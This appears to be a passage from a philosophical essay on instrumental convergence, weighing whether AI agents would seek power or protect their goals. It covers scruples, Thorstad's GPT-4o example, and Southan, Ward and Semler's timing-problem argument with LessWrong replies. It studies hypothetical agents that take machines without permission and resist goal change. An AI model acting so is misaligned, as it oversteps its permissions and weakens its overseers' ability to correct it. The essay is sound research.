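An agent's other desires can conflict with seeking power even when no one else has power over it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios treat an agent as a single optimizer whose one overriding goal fixes all its instrumental goals. Agents with many goals have to make trade-offs and compromises, or choose partly at random. Even a small scruple can be enough to stop an agent from taking power. If finishing by morning is worth 10, then after the fourth discovery taking the machines is worth 8.1 and asking is worth 7.5, so the agent will ask if it minds acting without permission by more than 0.6. A scruple that small is enough only because the agent has thought of asking. Otherwise its only alternative would have been to carry on, which is worth 6, and it would have needed a scruple of more than 2.1.

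Thorstad gives an example of a model that brings up such conflicts by itself. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and said that the goal was to save lives without creating needless harm. Thorstad argues that a system with this much moral understanding won't take a badly worded goal literally. A model's answer to a leading question is weak evidence of what it would do in the middle of a job, as the overnight agent's second night showed. Still, a model has to recognise a harm before it can weigh it, and better inference helps with that.

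Better reasoning helps, however, only if the model already cares about the harm. An agent can work out that seizing the pool would harm someone, but reasoning alone can't make it care. Tarsney points out that if Bostrom is right that intelligence can go with almost any final goal, training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will be averse to power. Thorstad's account of a dangerous agent also depends on what the agent values. Such an agent would either give human disempowerment far too little weight or value something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweighed disempowerment. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown such agents to be likely, but if one did exist, more reasoning would make it more dangerous.

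### Giving up the goal

An agent that changes its goals to be trusted does what Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable agents to avoid. The limit claim usually assumes that agents will protect their goals, because an agent whose goals might soon change is unlikely to accumulate power patiently.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. An agent that abandons a goal, they say, never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because any failure comes only after it has given up the goal.

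In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Her refusal conflicts with her old goal, but not with any goal she still has. The argument resembles the wide-scope reading of the rule about means, under which Jo can become coherent by no longer wanting to kill Jay.

The obvious objection is that Ronya acted irrationally on Monday. In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to, because she still wants the wall blue and pressing the button is necessary for that.

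The paper answers that it is normally irrational to ensure you will lack a means to your goal, but not when the means is the goal itself, because then you never fail to achieve a goal while you have it. The critic replies that irrationality about means consists of not taking the necessary means, rather than of failing to achieve the goal, and that Marian doesn't take the necessary means while she still has the goal.

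The critic's argument seems stronger. We judge people irrational for going to bed without setting an alarm, before we know whether they will oversleep.

Other commenters put the objection in terms of what an agent maximizes. Let V*ₜ* be the agent's values at time *t* and *sₜ* the state of the world then. Two agents might choose so as to make one of these as large as possible:

- the expected sum of V₀(*sₜ*), which judges every future state by present values;
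- the expected sum of V*ₜ*(*sₜ*), which judges each state by the values the agent will have at the time.

The first agent protects its values because a later self with different values would do less to fulfil the current ones. The second doesn't, but it is a strange agent that, as one commenter notes, would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve straight away. Rhys Southan, who took part in the discussion, answers that the argument claims only that dropping a goal isn't irrational, and that it isn't about either formula or a prediction of what agents will do. Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Southan also finds it plausible that people will build systems that guard their goals for other reasons, but then the prediction depends on facts about those systems and no longer covers every possible superintelligence.

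Another commenter traces the disagreement to the idea of a goal that is not also a desire, and Southan agrees that this idea needs more work. The dispositional analysis seems to leave little room for such a goal. On that analysis, wanting the wall painted means being disposed to do what would get it painted, and Marian believes that pressing the button would. If she has no disposition to press it, and nothing else is holding her back, that is some evidence that she has already stopped wanting a blue wall.

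The timing problem therefore weakens the limit claim less than it first appears to. Even if the objection succeeds, an agent that has a goal tonight still has a use for machines tonight. The objection matters more for slow strategies. In the earlier example of an endless job, where an agent could spend three steps without results to triple its output, acquiring machines was worthwhile only if each step counted for at least about 0.69 of the step before. An agent that counts each step for 0.9 of the one before easily meets that threshold. But suppose it also expects a 25 percent chance at each step of dropping the goal, after which it would do no more of the work. Each step then counts for only 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 of the one before, and the agent does better to carry on with the machines it has. If it could easily protect the goal, it would have reason to do that first.
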